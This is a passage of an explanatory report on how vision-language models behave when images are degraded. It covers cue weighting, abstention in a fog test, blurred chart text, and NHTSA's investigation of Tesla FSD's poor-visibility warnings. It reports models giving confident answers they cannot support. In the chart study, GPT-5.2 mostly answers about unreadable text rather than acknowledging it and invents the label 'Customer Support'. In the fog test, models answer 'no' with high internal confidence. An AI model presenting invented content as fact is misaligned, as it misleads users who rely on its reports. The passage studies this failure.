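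All four models' preferences shifted towards the text as the picture got blurrier. With weights fitted to each model, the formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3 4B. With the ideal observer's equal weights, it accounted for only 48% to 72%. A rule that follows only the stronger source accounted for 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to combine the two sources but weight them unequally. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, for instance, gave text about 56% to 68% as much weight as pictures.

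The formula uses each model's confidence in what the picture shows without testing whether that confidence is justified, so a good fit doesn't mean that it was. If a model treated a shapeless blur as strong evidence for "blue", the formula would count it as strong evidence too. The models in the fog test had this kind of misplaced confidence.

### Declining to answer

Fauzan and Surya also repeated their four-choice question with a fifth option for declining to answer. In one version the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in the other it was "I don't know". The table shows the results in percent at a visibility of 7.8 metres. Accuracy and confidence come from the original four-choice question.

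| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38 | 82 | 85 | 53 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31 | 68 | 97 | 85 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28 | 39 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36 | 82 | 92 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41 | 85 | 95 | 88 |

Even models that were highly confident in their guesses usually declined to answer when they had the option, especially when the option gave poor visibility as the reason. SmolVLM2's 100% doesn't show that it can tell when it cannot see, because it also chose "too unclear" for 96% of clear pictures. As visibility worsened, the other four models began declining more often at about the point where their accuracy fell, or before it. Declining early can lose correct answers. Qwen3-VL-4B declined about half the questions at a visibility of around 20 metres, where it would still have got more than 60% of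 them right.

The wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B. When the alternative was "I don't know", it named an object for more than half of the plain grey images. It also rarely chose "I don't know" for simulated underwater images, and declined fewer than a third of the questions even in the murkiest water. Fauzan and Surya simulated the water by removing red light far faster than blue, as pure water does.

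The form of the question mattered even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, with the options "yes", "no" and "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The four models that had often chosen this last option before now chose it for at most 10% of questions at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog they answered "no" almost every time, with an internal confidence of at least 92%. An abstention rate measured with one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another.

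Few users offer a chat model the option of declining, and declining isn't always the best response. If the labels on a chart's axis read 10, a blur and 30, a careful reader can work out that the blurred one is 20. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred one piece of text at a time in charts from scientific papers. A reader could infer the blurred text from the rest of the chart in 215 cases, but not in another 228. The researchers then asked eight chat models an open question about the blurred text, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

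When the text was unrecoverable, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases (one figure caption gives 90%). No other model did so in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 acknowledged it in 8% and supplied an answer in 96%, so some replies must have done both. One blurred label had read "Academic Funding", but GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini described the charts about equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100.

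GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable text more often when it had to describe the whole chart, in 23% of cases. Oamen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them give definite answers to direct questions. The small models in the fog test declined to answer far more often than GPT-5.2, probably mostly because the question gave them that option, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Adding such an option to a prompt is easy, but a developer would need to check how often the model then declines to answer when the picture is clear.

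When the text was recoverable, 66% of Gemini's answers were right, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 14% to 34% for the other six models. When it was unrecoverable, 5% to 14% of the models' answers were still right, so they must have used some context. These percentages exclude replies that gave no answer, which may favour Gemini if it declined the hardest cases.

### A driver-assistance system in poor visibility

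A car's software has to detect poor visibility before its own performance drops, because the driver needs time to take over. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car covers 62.5 metres in two and a half seconds. A warning that comes only when the system starts to fail would count as well timed in the fog test, but it could be too late on a road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), warns drivers of poor visibility in time. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. This software allegedly fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

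The regulator opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which does not mean that it has found a defect.

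NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common road conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Based on these incidents, NHTSA is concerned that FSD more generally fails to detect or warn of poor visibility, such as from glare and airborne obscurants. Crash reports can't show how often the software warned drivers in time, because a timely warning may prevent a crash.

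The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla has also said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes that crashes may have gone unreported as a result.
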